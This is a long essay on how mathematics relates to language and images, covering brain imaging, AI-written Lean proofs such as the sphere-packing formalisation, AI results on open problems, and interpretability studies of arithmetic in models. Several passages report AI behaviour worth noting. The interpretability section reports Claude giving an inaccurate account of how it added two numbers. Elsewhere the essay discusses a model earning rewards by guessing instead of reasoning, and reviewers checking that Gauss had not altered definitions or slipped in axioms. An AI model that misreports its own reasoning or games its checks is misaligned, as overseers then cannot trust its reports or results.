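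Brain scans of people reading code show much the same pattern as scans of mathematicians. In 2020 Anna Ivanova, Fedorenko and colleagues scanned 24 people who knew Python, a text-based language, and 19 who knew ScratchJr, a children's language whose instructions are pictures. The volunteers worked out what short programs would do and solved equivalent problems written as English sentences. The multiple-demand network, which is active during many difficult tasks, responded strongly to both kinds of code. The language network responded strongly to the English, only weakly to Python and hardly at all to ScratchJr.

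Yun-Fei Liu, Marina Bedny and colleagues scanned 15 expert Python programmers in the same year. Reading real code activated frontal and parietal areas, mainly on the left, more than remembering scrambled code did. These areas overlapped most with those the same people used for formal logic, somewhat less with those for algebra and very little with those for language. People who processed language more strongly on one side of the brain tended to process code on that side too, so the two may be connected as the brain develops.

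The studies reached different conclusions about whether code uses a general network for hard problems or something closer to logic. Both found that reading a designed language with its own grammar isn't much like reading English. Neither suggests that programmers translate code into pictures. Even understanding ScratchJr programs, which are made of pictures, depended mainly on the same network as understanding Python.

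### Why the analogy breaks down

You learn much less about a function from its type than about a proof from its theorem. A program that sorts a list of numbers and one that reverses it both have the type "list of numbers to list of numbers", and it matters which you run. But Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so the two versions of the odd-number proof are interchangeable. This makes sense if you only want to know that the theorem is true. Readers who want to know why need a particular proof, and Lean has no rule for choosing it.

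Using a program also tests it. Bessis points out that people can release ordinary software and let users find the faults, whereas Lean code "never runs anywhere" and stays in a library until someone needs it for another theorem. This is slightly overstated, since Lean rechecks the library as it changes and Mathlib's maintainers track how long that takes. But a proof can pass every check and still be useless to the people who might have built on it. Programmers care about readers too, and Harold Abelson and Gerald Sussman insist in a famous textbook that programs are mainly for people to read. Still, a badly written program that works has some value to people who never read its code.

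The history of programming also counts against the idea that text is just a poor way to record visual thoughts. People have been building visual programming languages for decades. LabVIEW, released in 1986, lets engineers control laboratory instruments by drawing wires between boxes, and Scratch is popular for teaching children. Professional programmers could have switched to visual languages if text were holding them back, but nearly all still write text.

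In the early 1990s Thomas Green and Marian Petre compared LabVIEW diagrams with equivalent text. People took longer to answer questions about the diagrams, even if they were experienced with LabVIEW. Fred Brooks had given a likely reason in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. A building has a shape, so a plan can show it, but software doesn't exist in space. If you try to draw it, you get several graphs on top of one another, such as one for the order of the steps and one for the movement of data.

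That argument applies better to algebra than to geometry, because a knot or a torus does have a shape. Text also has practical advantages that have little to do with thinking: it is easy to search, and software can show which lines have changed between two versions. But a 2007 study by Mauro Cherubini and colleagues found that developers at Microsoft still sketched on whiteboards to understand and discuss code, and that most of the sketches were temporary. This resembles Thurston's account of mathematicians, who draw for a colleague and then write a paper. Text seems to be good for storing a large, exact structure that many people will change, and less good for first explaining the idea.

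### Two hundred thousand lines on sphere packing

In 2016, Maryna Viazovska proved that no arrangement of equal spheres in eight dimensions is denser than the E8 arrangement, which fills about 25% of the space. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown in 2003 that any function meeting certain conditions gives an upper limit on the density. Viazovska constructed a function whose limit equals the density of E8. She and four colleagues soon did the same for 24 dimensions.

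In 2024 Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began to formalise the eight-dimensional proof in Lean. They and their colleagues wrote the definitions, a detailed plan in ordinary mathematics and about 20,000 lines of code. An AI company called Math, Inc. contributed some pieces in late 2025 and then stopped communicating. At the end of January 2026 its chief executive told Hariharan that its system, Gauss, had finished.

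Starting from the team's plan and code, Gauss had taken five days to finish work that the team had expected to take another six months. Gauss then formalised the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American (*What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*) that this time the company had given Gauss only the paper. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) puts the whole formalisation at about 200,000 lines, down from 500,000 at its longest.

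Lean checked every step of the proof, but people had to check that the axioms, definitions and final statement were right. *The Math Is Haunted* shows that if you add the axiom 2 = 3, Lean will accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 6. In the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, the maintainers say they made sure Gauss hadn't changed any definitions or added any axioms, and looked for tricks that might make Lean accept an invalid proof. The final statement for eight dimensions is one line long and depends on definitions that people wrote before Gauss took over. A mathematician who knows Lean can read the statement and definitions and be confident that the theorem is the right one.

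It is less clear which proof Lean checked. The team's plan already differed from Viazovska's paper, because it used Seewoo Lee's newer argument for the last part. Hariharan and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they were still investigating how closely the code followed even the plan. So they knew the theorem was correct, which nobody had doubted, but didn't yet know exactly how the machine's proof worked.

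Bessis called the result a "200,000-line unaudited vibe-coded blob", meaning that an AI had written the code and nobody had properly read it. He mainly objects that it has no intelligible interface, meaning a set of clear definitions and lemmas that other people could use. He quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who calls turning a one-off formal proof into general, reusable mathematics that fits with everything else "canonization". Kontorovich says this is very difficult and can change the definitions and sometimes even the theorem. Thurston thought this same work would take up most of the effort. *Canonization and the Overhang* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary software, contrasting code that passes its tests with code that leaves a team ready to improve it. This contrast is close to Naur's point about the compiler.

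Hariharan and colleagues, who worked with the code, found that Gauss made many small definitions with few lemmas attached, repeated itself instead of writing reusable lemmas, and produced single proofs that ran to hundreds of lines. It also proved that 4 = 2 + 2, along with special cases of theorems already in Mathlib. Shortening the code for the eight-dimensional case from 80,000 lines to 60,000 was harder than generating it.

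"Unintelligible" and "unaudited" are too strong for the eight-dimensional code. Loeffler (2026), in *Formalizing modular forms*, calls its quality after further trimming "not brilliant (but not terrible either)". The code also contains a reusable general theorem about modular forms, the functions that Viazovska's proof depends on.

The angriest objection was about incentives. Avigad (2026) writes in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that the formalisation by itself is "close to worthless", because the team had wanted to understand the results better and build a library for later work. Bessis thinks Math, Inc. took the credit for being first and left no reward for whoever cleans up. Patrick Massot, an expert on formal proof, warned that AI companies would turn the area into a "giant radioactive wasteland" and advised young people to choose less glamorous projects.

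Math, Inc. accepts that a proof that compiles is "not the end of the story". It has agreed to help clean up the proof, and used Gauss itself for a first round. Others question whether ugly code is such a problem. Buzzard needs a great deal of known theory about elliptic curves for a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In *sloplib* (2026), he wrote that current AI tools could probably formalize this theory, with proofs perhaps ten times too long, and asked what exactly would be wrong with that.

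The best defence is that people can use a theorem without reading its proof, just as they can use a sorting program without reading its code. Anyone who wants to use the density of E8 needs only the one-line statement. This argument is convincing for a final result whose definitions people have already checked. It is weaker for the thousands of smaller results inside the proof, which use definitions that Gauss created for them. These results also need maintenance. When Aryal tried to compile the sphere-packing code against a newer version of Mathlib in October 2026, 20% of its theorems failed.

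OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics has 26 million lines, more than ten times as many as Mathlib. Aryal compiled 96 of its 524 projects and measured whether the intermediate claims in their proofs were worth making. The claims lengthened 40% of the proofs, compared with 13% in Mathlib. Mathlib's proofs achieved 73% of the shortening possible through good use of such claims, while OpenAI's achieved 31%. Among proofs that don't call automatic tools, the gap was narrower, with 86% for Mathlib and 55% for OpenAI.

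These figures measure only length, and a claim that saves no space may still help a reader. Mathlib is also an unusually polished standard for comparison. On some simpler measures, such as unused assumptions, human research projects looked as untidy as OpenAI's. But good intermediate claims are one of the main ways a proof, like a program, shows how its author divided up the problem, and the AI systems seem to be worse at choosing them.

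Tau Ceti, another library built on Mathlib, divides the work differently. AI systems write the proofs, and according to *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026), people write the roadmaps and the review criteria.

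## Whether a language model can learn mathematics from text

The AI systems that now write Lean libraries run on language models, which start by learning to predict text. If mathematicians do much of their thinking in something other than text, it is surprising that this works. As recently as 2025, several people argued that it couldn't work, or that nobody should trust the results. They were right about some things, but their arguments have flaws.

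### Language in the brain and language in the data

Benjamin Riley, who founded a venture called Cognitive Resonance, made the best-known argument in an essay for The Verge in November 2025. Its steps are roughly:

1. According to neuroscience, human thinking is largely independent of language.
2. Chatbots learn correlations between words, or parts of words, and use them to predict text. They are therefore models of language.
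3. So we have little reason to expect that better models of language will ever match human intelligence.

beSpacific's *Large language mistake* reprints Riley's description of how chatbots work. Landymore, in *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, quotes his conclusion that they merely "emulate the communicative function of language".

Riley took the neuroscience from Fedorenko and colleagues, and it holds up fairly well for mathematics, as the brain scans and the men with aphasia showed. But it concerns which parts of the brain do what, while Riley's conclusion depends on what a system can learn from text. rollofthedice2 makes this objection in *The Larger Language Mistake*. Two abilities can use separate areas of the brain even when the sentences one produces are full of information about the other.

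Suppose a model has to predict what comes after "The first 137 odd numbers add up to", where the right continuation is 18,769. Hardly any document contains that sentence, so memorising text helps little, and the reliable way to predict the number is to square 137. Training a system to predict text can therefore push it towards doing arithmetic, even if arithmetic isn't language.

Fedorenko seems to accept the general point. In the 2024 review *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova, Fedorenko and colleagues warn against assuming that anything good at language must be good at thinking. But they also say that much of human cognition can be "conveyed through language and thus learned from language", whether or not the underlying abilities are linguistic. They expected prediction alone to teach a model grammar, but not necessarily reasoning.

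Riley replies that people know many things they can't put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. According to rollofthedice2, a reader could infer what riding involves from a sufficiently detailed description. That is a weak answer about bicycles, since nobody learns to ride by reading, but it is a better one about mathematics, because a proof can be made of text. Whatever Thurston knew about foliations but couldn't put into words presumably influenced which lemmas he wrote down, though the trouble readers had with those papers suggests that the influence can be hard to detect.

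Riley also made a narrower claim, which rollofthedice2 quotes, that "scaling up linguistic data will not be sufficient" to produce the all-knowing machines that AI companies promise. Language models' success in mathematics doesn't refute this claim, because the models that succeeded also had other training.

### Learning from failure

About two weeks after Riley's essay, Fortnow raised a different problem in *Learning the Mathematical Process*. The internet has plenty of text and video on how to solve competition problems, but research papers contain little more than theorems and proofs. A system trained on papers therefore gets almost no information about how mathematicians found their results. Fortnow imagined fitting every mathematician with a camera to record their conversations and failed ideas, but doubted that even this would be enough, because most breakthroughs happen inside people's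 heads and the people who have them can rarely explain how.

Fortnow was right about papers, but models also learn from less polished text. In *Thinking Machines*, Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2025) point out that on forums and in tutorials, phrases like "Hold on a second" often come just before somebody corrects a mistake. A model trained on such text learns to associate these phrases with reconsidering.

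More importantly, a model can produce its own failures. Developers give it problems whose answers a program can check, and reward it for getting them right. Suppose the problem is to add up the first 50 odd numbers. The model writes eight solutions, each with its own chain of thought, and two reach the correct answer, 2500. The program gives those two a score of 1 and the other six a score of 0, so the average is 0.25. The right solutions are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the text of the right solutions more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, roughly in proportion to those differences.

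Over many problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers become more common, without anyone having to write them down. These habits might include trying a small case first or giving up on an approach that isn't working. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this kind of training raised its R1-Zero model's score on an American school competition from 15.6% to 71%, without any worked examples of reasoning at that stage.

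For formal proofs, a proof assistant can do the checking. Asperti and colleagues describe rewards for completing a proof, or just for choosing a valid tactic. Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, calls Lean's compiler an "incorruptible referee" and considers this training one of the main reasons that AI improved so much at mathematics. Fortnow's post similarly ends by suggesting that if machines can't learn by watching mathematicians, perhaps they could learn as graduate students do, by "learning from endless failure".

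A critic could reply that a model can earn a reward for the right answer without reasoning well. A model that notices the pattern 1, 4, 9, 16 and guesses that the fiftieth term is 2500 gets the same reward as one that proves the theorem. Checking whole proofs in Lean prevents this, since a guess won't compile. But this check doesn't reward choosing a good question or a useful definition, and most papers don't show how to make those choices either.

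Some evidence suggests that this gap matters. In 2023 a group including Yang-Hui He proposed the Birch Test, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. To pass, an AI system must produce a conjecture without human help, and the conjecture must be clear enough to state and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. He wrote in late 2026 that no major conjecture from an AI had passed. The closest case he describes is a wave-like pattern in data about elliptic curves, which number theorists are still trying to explain, but he and his colleagues had guided the search. Training by reward seems to teach models how to search for a proof, but it is less clear that it teaches them what is worth proving.

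### The order of the steps

A finished proof leaves out the author's failed attempts, but it preserves some of the author's choices, such as the order of the steps. A model that learned only the logic of a proof should assign equal probability to equally valid orders.

In the odd-number proof, for example, a writer might put:

1 + 3 + … + (2k + 1) = k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)²

The equations are true in all six orders of the three expressions. But it would be strange to write k² + 2k + 1 first, then the sum, then (k + 1)², because the middle expression would no longer show how to get from the first to the last.

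Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024), in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, tested whether language models share this preference. They took ten rules and short proofs from an earlier study in which mathematicians saw them in unnatural orders and said whether anything seemed wrong. They put each one in every possible order and measured the surprisal of each version, which is how unlikely the text is according to a model. They used four small models, two of them specially trained on mathematics.

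In nine of the ten examples, the models gave the natural order a clearly higher probability than most other orders. In seven of these, it was the most likely order for every model, and in the other two only a few similar orders were more likely. The exception was the product rule from calculus, written with f and g instead of f(x) and g(x). Mathematicians in the earlier study had also found that notation odd, and when the researchers switched to f(x) and g(x), the natural order again came out as more likely.

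To test whether the models' preference came from having these examples in their training data, Boguraev and colleagues reworded the proofs and replaced the variables with emojis, and the preference mostly remained.

In another experiment, GPT-4o turned an equation into a word problem, then worked out the equation from the word problem. It recovered the original equation 52% of the time, but almost never produced the reversed version, which is logically equivalent. The word problem had therefore kept some information about which way round the equation was written.

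So models learn something from text about how people present mathematics, as well as what follows from what. But a low surprisal shows only that an order resembles those in the model's training text, not that the model could explain why the order is better. Boguraev and colleagues note that other researchers treat sensitivity to order as a weakness, since shuffling the premises of a problem can make a model worse at solving it. A model that assigns higher probability to natural orders can also still write proofs that are hard to read, as the poorly chosen intermediate claims in OpenAI's Lean library show.

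### Has the model learned the right addition?

Philosophers have a more general worry about learning from examples, which is that any finite list of examples fits many rules. This is why the number of regions in a circle seemed to keep doubling. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, apply this worry to AI, using a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's writings.

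Kripke invented an operation called "quus", which gives the same results as "plus" until the numbers get larger than anyone has ever added, and different results after that. Every sum that people have written down fits both. A language model learns from a finite amount of text, so we can't be certain that it has learned plus rather than quus. The difference could also appear with small numbers. Tanswell and Berg imagine a model for which 2 + 2 equals 4 except on line 1389 of a proof, where it equals 5.

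They conclude that even a model with a perfect record can't give us proper mathematical justification for a theorem. We could be almost certain that its proofs were right, but only in the way we can be almost certain that a number is prime after it has passed many random tests. Their conclusion is about what we are entitled to believe, not about whether the model has learned addition, which it may well have.

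One objection is that nobody has seen a student add every pair of numbers either. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows they rarely end up with different concepts. Language models are more like an alien intelligence, and already respond in ways nobody can predict. For example, early models reliably gave the standard proof that √2 is irrational, but often failed to adapt it to √3 or √23.

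This is a good reason to be cautious about the models of a few years ago, but it doesn't support a conclusion about all future models. If long experience can help reassure us about people, there seems to be no reason it could never do the same for machines.

Lean provides a better answer because its definition of addition doesn't depend on what any model has learned. If a model wrote 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1389, Lean would reject the proof. Tanswell and Berg object that when a language model translates an ordinary proof into Lean, the translation might be valid but prove a different statement or add an extra axiom. That can happen, but even if the model's concepts are strange, people can catch it by checking the axioms, definitions and final statement, as they did for sphere packing.

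The objection is stronger for proofs that a model writes only in prose. Tanswell and Berg argue that these are harder to check than human proofs. A referee usually trusts a competent author with the routine parts and concentrates on the main ideas, but a language model can make a mistake anywhere, in the same confident style. It is also harder to stay alert for mistakes as they become rarer. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, not all of them with Lean proofs. According to Yang-Hui He, mathematicians generally agree that the papers range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong.

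### From school geometry to open problems

In 2024, AlphaGeometry, a system built by Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University, solved hard geometry problems without using a diagram. Each problem was entered as a list of statements such as "D is the midpoint of BC". A program used fixed rules to work out everything that followed from the statements. If that didn't solve the problem, a language model added a point or a line to the figure, and the program ran again.

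To prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, for instance, AlphaGeometry's language model might suggest adding the midpoint D of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles match. A person would probably think of this by looking at the triangle, but the model produces it as a short string of symbols. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, close to the average for a gold medallist.

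The researchers trained AlphaGeometry's language model on 100 million computer-generated theorems and proofs. It learned from text, but not from anything mathematicians had written, so it is poor evidence about how much the written record contains.

Later systems moved towards ordinary language. At the 2024 Olympiad, DeepMind entered a new version of AlphaGeometry together with AlphaProof, which was trained by reinforcement learning and writes proofs in Lean. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. Together the systems scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. In 2025, models from DeepMind and OpenAI worked from the original wording and wrote their proofs in prose. Each scored 35 points, enough for gold.

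Both models solved the geometry problem that year. The problem they failed was to cover a 2025-by-2025 grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible while leaving one square bare in every row and column. Very few of the human contestants solved it either, so the models' failure may not reflect a lack of spatial thinking.

Some people suspected that the models were copying. A commenter on *Learning the Mathematical Process* quoted DeepMind's statement that it had given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems, along with general hints. Another reader quoted the computer scientist Peter Shor, who had noticed that models did well on questions with many solutions online and badly on questions with few or none. Open problems are the best test of this, because they have no published solution to copy.

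### Points, waves and spheres

The first prominent open problem settled this way was Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, since most points have four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points.

Erdős found a way to get more unit distances from the grid. If neighbouring points are 1 apart, then each point far enough from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². It has 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 turns the distances of √65 into unit distances, which gives about 8n pairs if the grid is large enough. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but the gain grows very slowly. Erdős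 conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had proved Erdős wrong. The proof starts from an algebraic way to describe his trick, using numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. With these numbers, 5 factorises as (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives, for example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. These correspond to moving 4 across and 7 up, or 8 across and 1 down, both of length √65. The number of directions for a move of that length therefore depends on how 65 factorises.

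The model replaced these numbers with more complicated number systems, whose symmetries give many more such moves. For infinitely many values of n, its arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ greater than 0. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. In Erdős's arrangements, the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1 shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the new arrangements eventually have more pairs than his, by a factor that grows without limit.

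According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the team gave the conjecture to an internal language model trained for general reasoning. OpenAI says the model had no special training in mathematics. The model wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, and OpenAI also published a shortened version of the model's chain of thought.

Riley had predicted that AI would only "remix and recycle our knowledge". That is partly true of this result, since number theorists already knew the tools. But experts in geometry had missed the connection for almost 80 years, so remixing can evidently produce important mathematics. The result is weaker evidence of spatial ability, because the answer comes from algebra even though the question is about a picture.

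The same is partly true of the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can focus very intensely at one moment, as when ripples from the edge of a round pond meet in the middle. The conjecture says, roughly, that the most extreme focusing can't last, so at a typical moment it is much weaker. This implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture says that a set containing a needle pointing in each direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if the set has zero volume.

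Human mathematicians had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. An OpenAI model proved local smoothing in all dimensions on 18 October 2026. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that the key was a newly constructed differential equation. This makes the proof harder to dismiss as recycling. The model's proof was in prose, a Lean version followed a day later, and OpenAI released both. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts would need to turn into understanding.

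In the most recent and most spatial result, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture on 4 December 2026. The ordinary four-dimensional sphere is the set of points at a fixed distance from a centre in five-dimensional space. The model constructed an exotic sphere, which you can match with the ordinary one point by point without tearing anything, but every such matching has a crease somewhere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the proof for one such sphere, while the six accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many.

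One of the model's two proofs uses a method, developed by Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich, that people usually explain with pictures. You remove some balls from a four-dimensional space and run a surface between them, so that it meets the boundary of each ball in a set of closed loops. Each ball gets an algebraic label calculated from its loops. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, calls this arrangement a "lasagna filling" and shows a drawing of two equivalent ones. The rules for when two fillings are equivalent give an algebraic object that can be used to distinguish some four-dimensional spaces.

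The model used this theory in written papers. But Lean has checked the other proof, which counts solutions to equations for objects called monopoles. Morrison joked that, without a Lean proof, the lasagna argument might be nonsense, and has invited people to use their own AI systems to formalise it. So the spatial theorem is certain because of a proof based on equations, rather than the one that people draw.

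Yang-Hui He sees no pattern so far in the types of problem AI systems have solved, though we might expect mainly algebraic ones if text suited algebra better than geometry. Most of the solved problems have been in combinatorics and number theory, partly because mathematicians had convenient lists of such problems to try. One exception came in August 2026, when an internal Claude model settled an old question about the six-dimensional sphere by showing that it has a complex structure, which means that complex numbers can serve as coordinates near every point in a consistent way. The paper is about 120 pages long, and Claude then translated the whole proof into Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published the same month, includes work in high-dimensional geometry.

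### Taking the pictures away

These results show that a system trained largely on text and producing only text can do research-level mathematics, including geometry and topology. They don't show that text alone is enough, because the leading models also learn from images. A model trained on millions of photographs and diagrams might use something it learned from them even when it writes only symbols. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* (2025) already listed visual perception alongside mathematics among o3's strengths. OpenAI's announcement of the unit distance result doesn't describe the model's training data.

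The evidence is clearer at the Olympiad level. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and DeepSeekMath-V2 both took only text, and DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, reached gold-medal standard on that year's Olympiad problems. It would be surprising if text were enough for the Olympiad but not for research, though the results so far do not rule this out.

Researchers could test whether a model needs figures to learn mathematics by training two models from scratch with the same design, text and reward training. One would also train on the figures from its papers and textbooks. The other would get an equal amount of extra text, so that it didn't have less to learn from. They would then test both models on problems stated in words, from algebra to knots and surfaces. If the model with figures did better on knots but not on algebra, the figures would be supplying something the text lacked. If the two did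 equally well on everything, the figures would be unnecessary for that kind of model.

The hard part would be deciding what counts as a picture. Mathematicians often draw their figures by typing commands with coordinates, and a model trained on the source files of their papers would receive those commands as text. A fair test would need a third model trained on neither the figures nor the commands. Conversely, an image file may contain nothing spatial. In 2017 Yang-Hui He coloured the entries in tables of whole numbers that describe certain complicated spaces, using purple for 0, green for 1 and red for 2. A neural network learned to predict a property of the space from the coloured grid with more than 90% accuracy, even though the grid looked nothing like the space.

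The comparison also wouldn't test the more ambitious claims about space. According to Landymore, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks language models will never reach general intelligence, and favours systems that learn from physical data about the three-dimensional world. A model could prove theorems about four-dimensional spheres and still fail at practical spatial problems, such as how to get a sofa up the stairs. And if the text-only model did as well as the others on knots, it might still be working with something like a picture built from the words, rather than with the words themselves.

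## How language models represent mathematics inside, and whether drawing helps them

A language model computes with lists of numbers, so a model trained only on text might still work with something like a picture. Software splits the input into tokens, which can be words, numbers or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The model updates these lists in a series of layers, where each token's list can draw on the lists of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to score every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

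These lists are the model's activations. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemma 4 that has 48 layers and uses 3,840 numbers for each token. Each run outputs only one token, often a single digit, so the text contains very little of the model's computation.

Researchers can record every activation in a language model, replace some with activations from another run, and see whether the answer changes. This shows whether the original activations contribute to the answer or merely accompany it, which brain scans couldn't establish for mental imagery.

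### Adding on a circle

The most complete explanation so far is of a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round, so that six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. They used a clock with 113 hours and trained the network on 30% of the possible sums. At first it got only those sums right, but after about 10,000 passes through them it began to get the others right too.

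By then the network was placing the numbers on circles. To see how this helps, measure angles clockwise from the top of an ordinary clock, so that 8 o'clock is at 240 degrees and 6 o'clock at 180. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

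- cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
- sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The cosine and sine of 240 degrees are −0.5 and about −0.866, and those of 180 degrees are −1 and 0. The cosine of the sum is therefore (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5, and its sine is about (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, so the answer is 2 o'clock.

On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring hours are only about 3 degrees apart and easy to confuse. The network avoided this problem by using five circles, and adding 1 moves you by a different angle on each. On one of them, it moves you about 166 degrees, so neighbouring numbers are nearly opposite each other. Each circle gives every possible answer a score, which is highest when the answer's angle matches the sum's, and the network adds up the scores. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score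 5 and the next number up would score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the five circles, which reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Removing all the other periodic patterns slightly improved its performance. But networks can learn different methods if the training settings change, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes.

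The trigonometry also doesn't depend on the numbers being given as symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating network that learned clock addition from pictures of numbers and used the same identities. The circles seem to come from the arithmetic, since numbers that wrap round fit naturally on a circle.

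### How language models add 36 and 59

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap round, but the last digit returns to 0 after 9. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three language models, each with six to eight billion parameters, represent the numbers from 0 to 99 using a straight line and four circles. One circle repeats every 2 numbers, and the others repeat every 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use that word for the whole arrangement.

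The models add two numbers by combining their positions on each circle. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Steps in the circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The largest circle would be enough if the model could read positions on it perfectly. But 94 and 95 are less than 4 degrees apart on it, so the smaller circles help to separate them.

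GPT-J, the model that Kantamneni and Tegmark examined most closely, adds two numbers in stages. Layers 9 to 14 copy the numbers' positions to the end of the sum, layers 14 to 18 combine them, and the remaining layers turn the result into scores for possible answers.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave them a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted activations calculated from the helix formula for the right number. In GPT-J, this raised the right answer's score 86% as much as inserting the model's real activations did. When the task was to multiply a number by 1.5 or solve x − a = 0, it raised the score only about two-thirds as much as the real activations did. So the helix is a good account of how these models add, but they must also store something about numbers that it leaves out.

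Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59 using two routes at once. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92, and the other computed its last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Combining the two gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but Claude hadn't used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to find its own way of doing the sums in one go.

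The part of Claude that combines a final 6 with a final 9 also became active in text that contained no sum, such as a list of references that gave volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* just before the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and Claude used the same part to predict the final 5. We would not expect this from a model that had only memorised sums written as "36 + 59 =".

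Carrying is harder for a language model than for a child with a pencil, because the model writes the leftmost digit first and has to work out in advance whether a carry is coming. The child starts with the rightmost column, so each carry is ready when it's needed. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that models handle this by looking one digit ahead. That is enough for 136 + 259, because 3 + 5 can't produce a carry even if the last column adds 1 to it. It fails for 147 + 253 because the middle digits add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on whether the last column produces a carry. Here 7 + 3 makes 10, so the 1 carries through the middle column and the answer is 400.

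This shortcut works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails with several, because the carries can be larger and one column is less often enough to determine them. A model can avoid this problem by writing out the columns from right to left before it gives the answer, which would make the writing part of the calculation.

### What the circles show

The circles and helices found in language models do not show that the models picture numbers. Researchers draw the circle in a plot that the model is not given. They search thousands of numbers inside the model for two combinations that trace out a circle, then plot one combination against the other.

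A defender of the visual view could answer that nobody sees a mental image in that sense either. The circles are close to picture-like in Kosslyn's sense, because positions on them correspond to numbers and the models use those positions to add. However, the models do this only by multiplying and adding sines and cosines, which we could just as well call algebra.

A model's activations can also form a circle that plays no part in the calculation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, questions such as which month is six months after August. Its activations for the month names form a circle in calendar order. The model finds the answer by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14 and converting 14 into February, rather than by moving six steps round the circle.

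They showed this by moving activations from one question to another. When they moved activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". When they moved activations from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14 and was no more likely than before to name a month. Some questions about months, such as which month is twenty months after October, were too hard for the model, but the same test still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. The model could add 10 and 20 but had trouble converting 30 to June.

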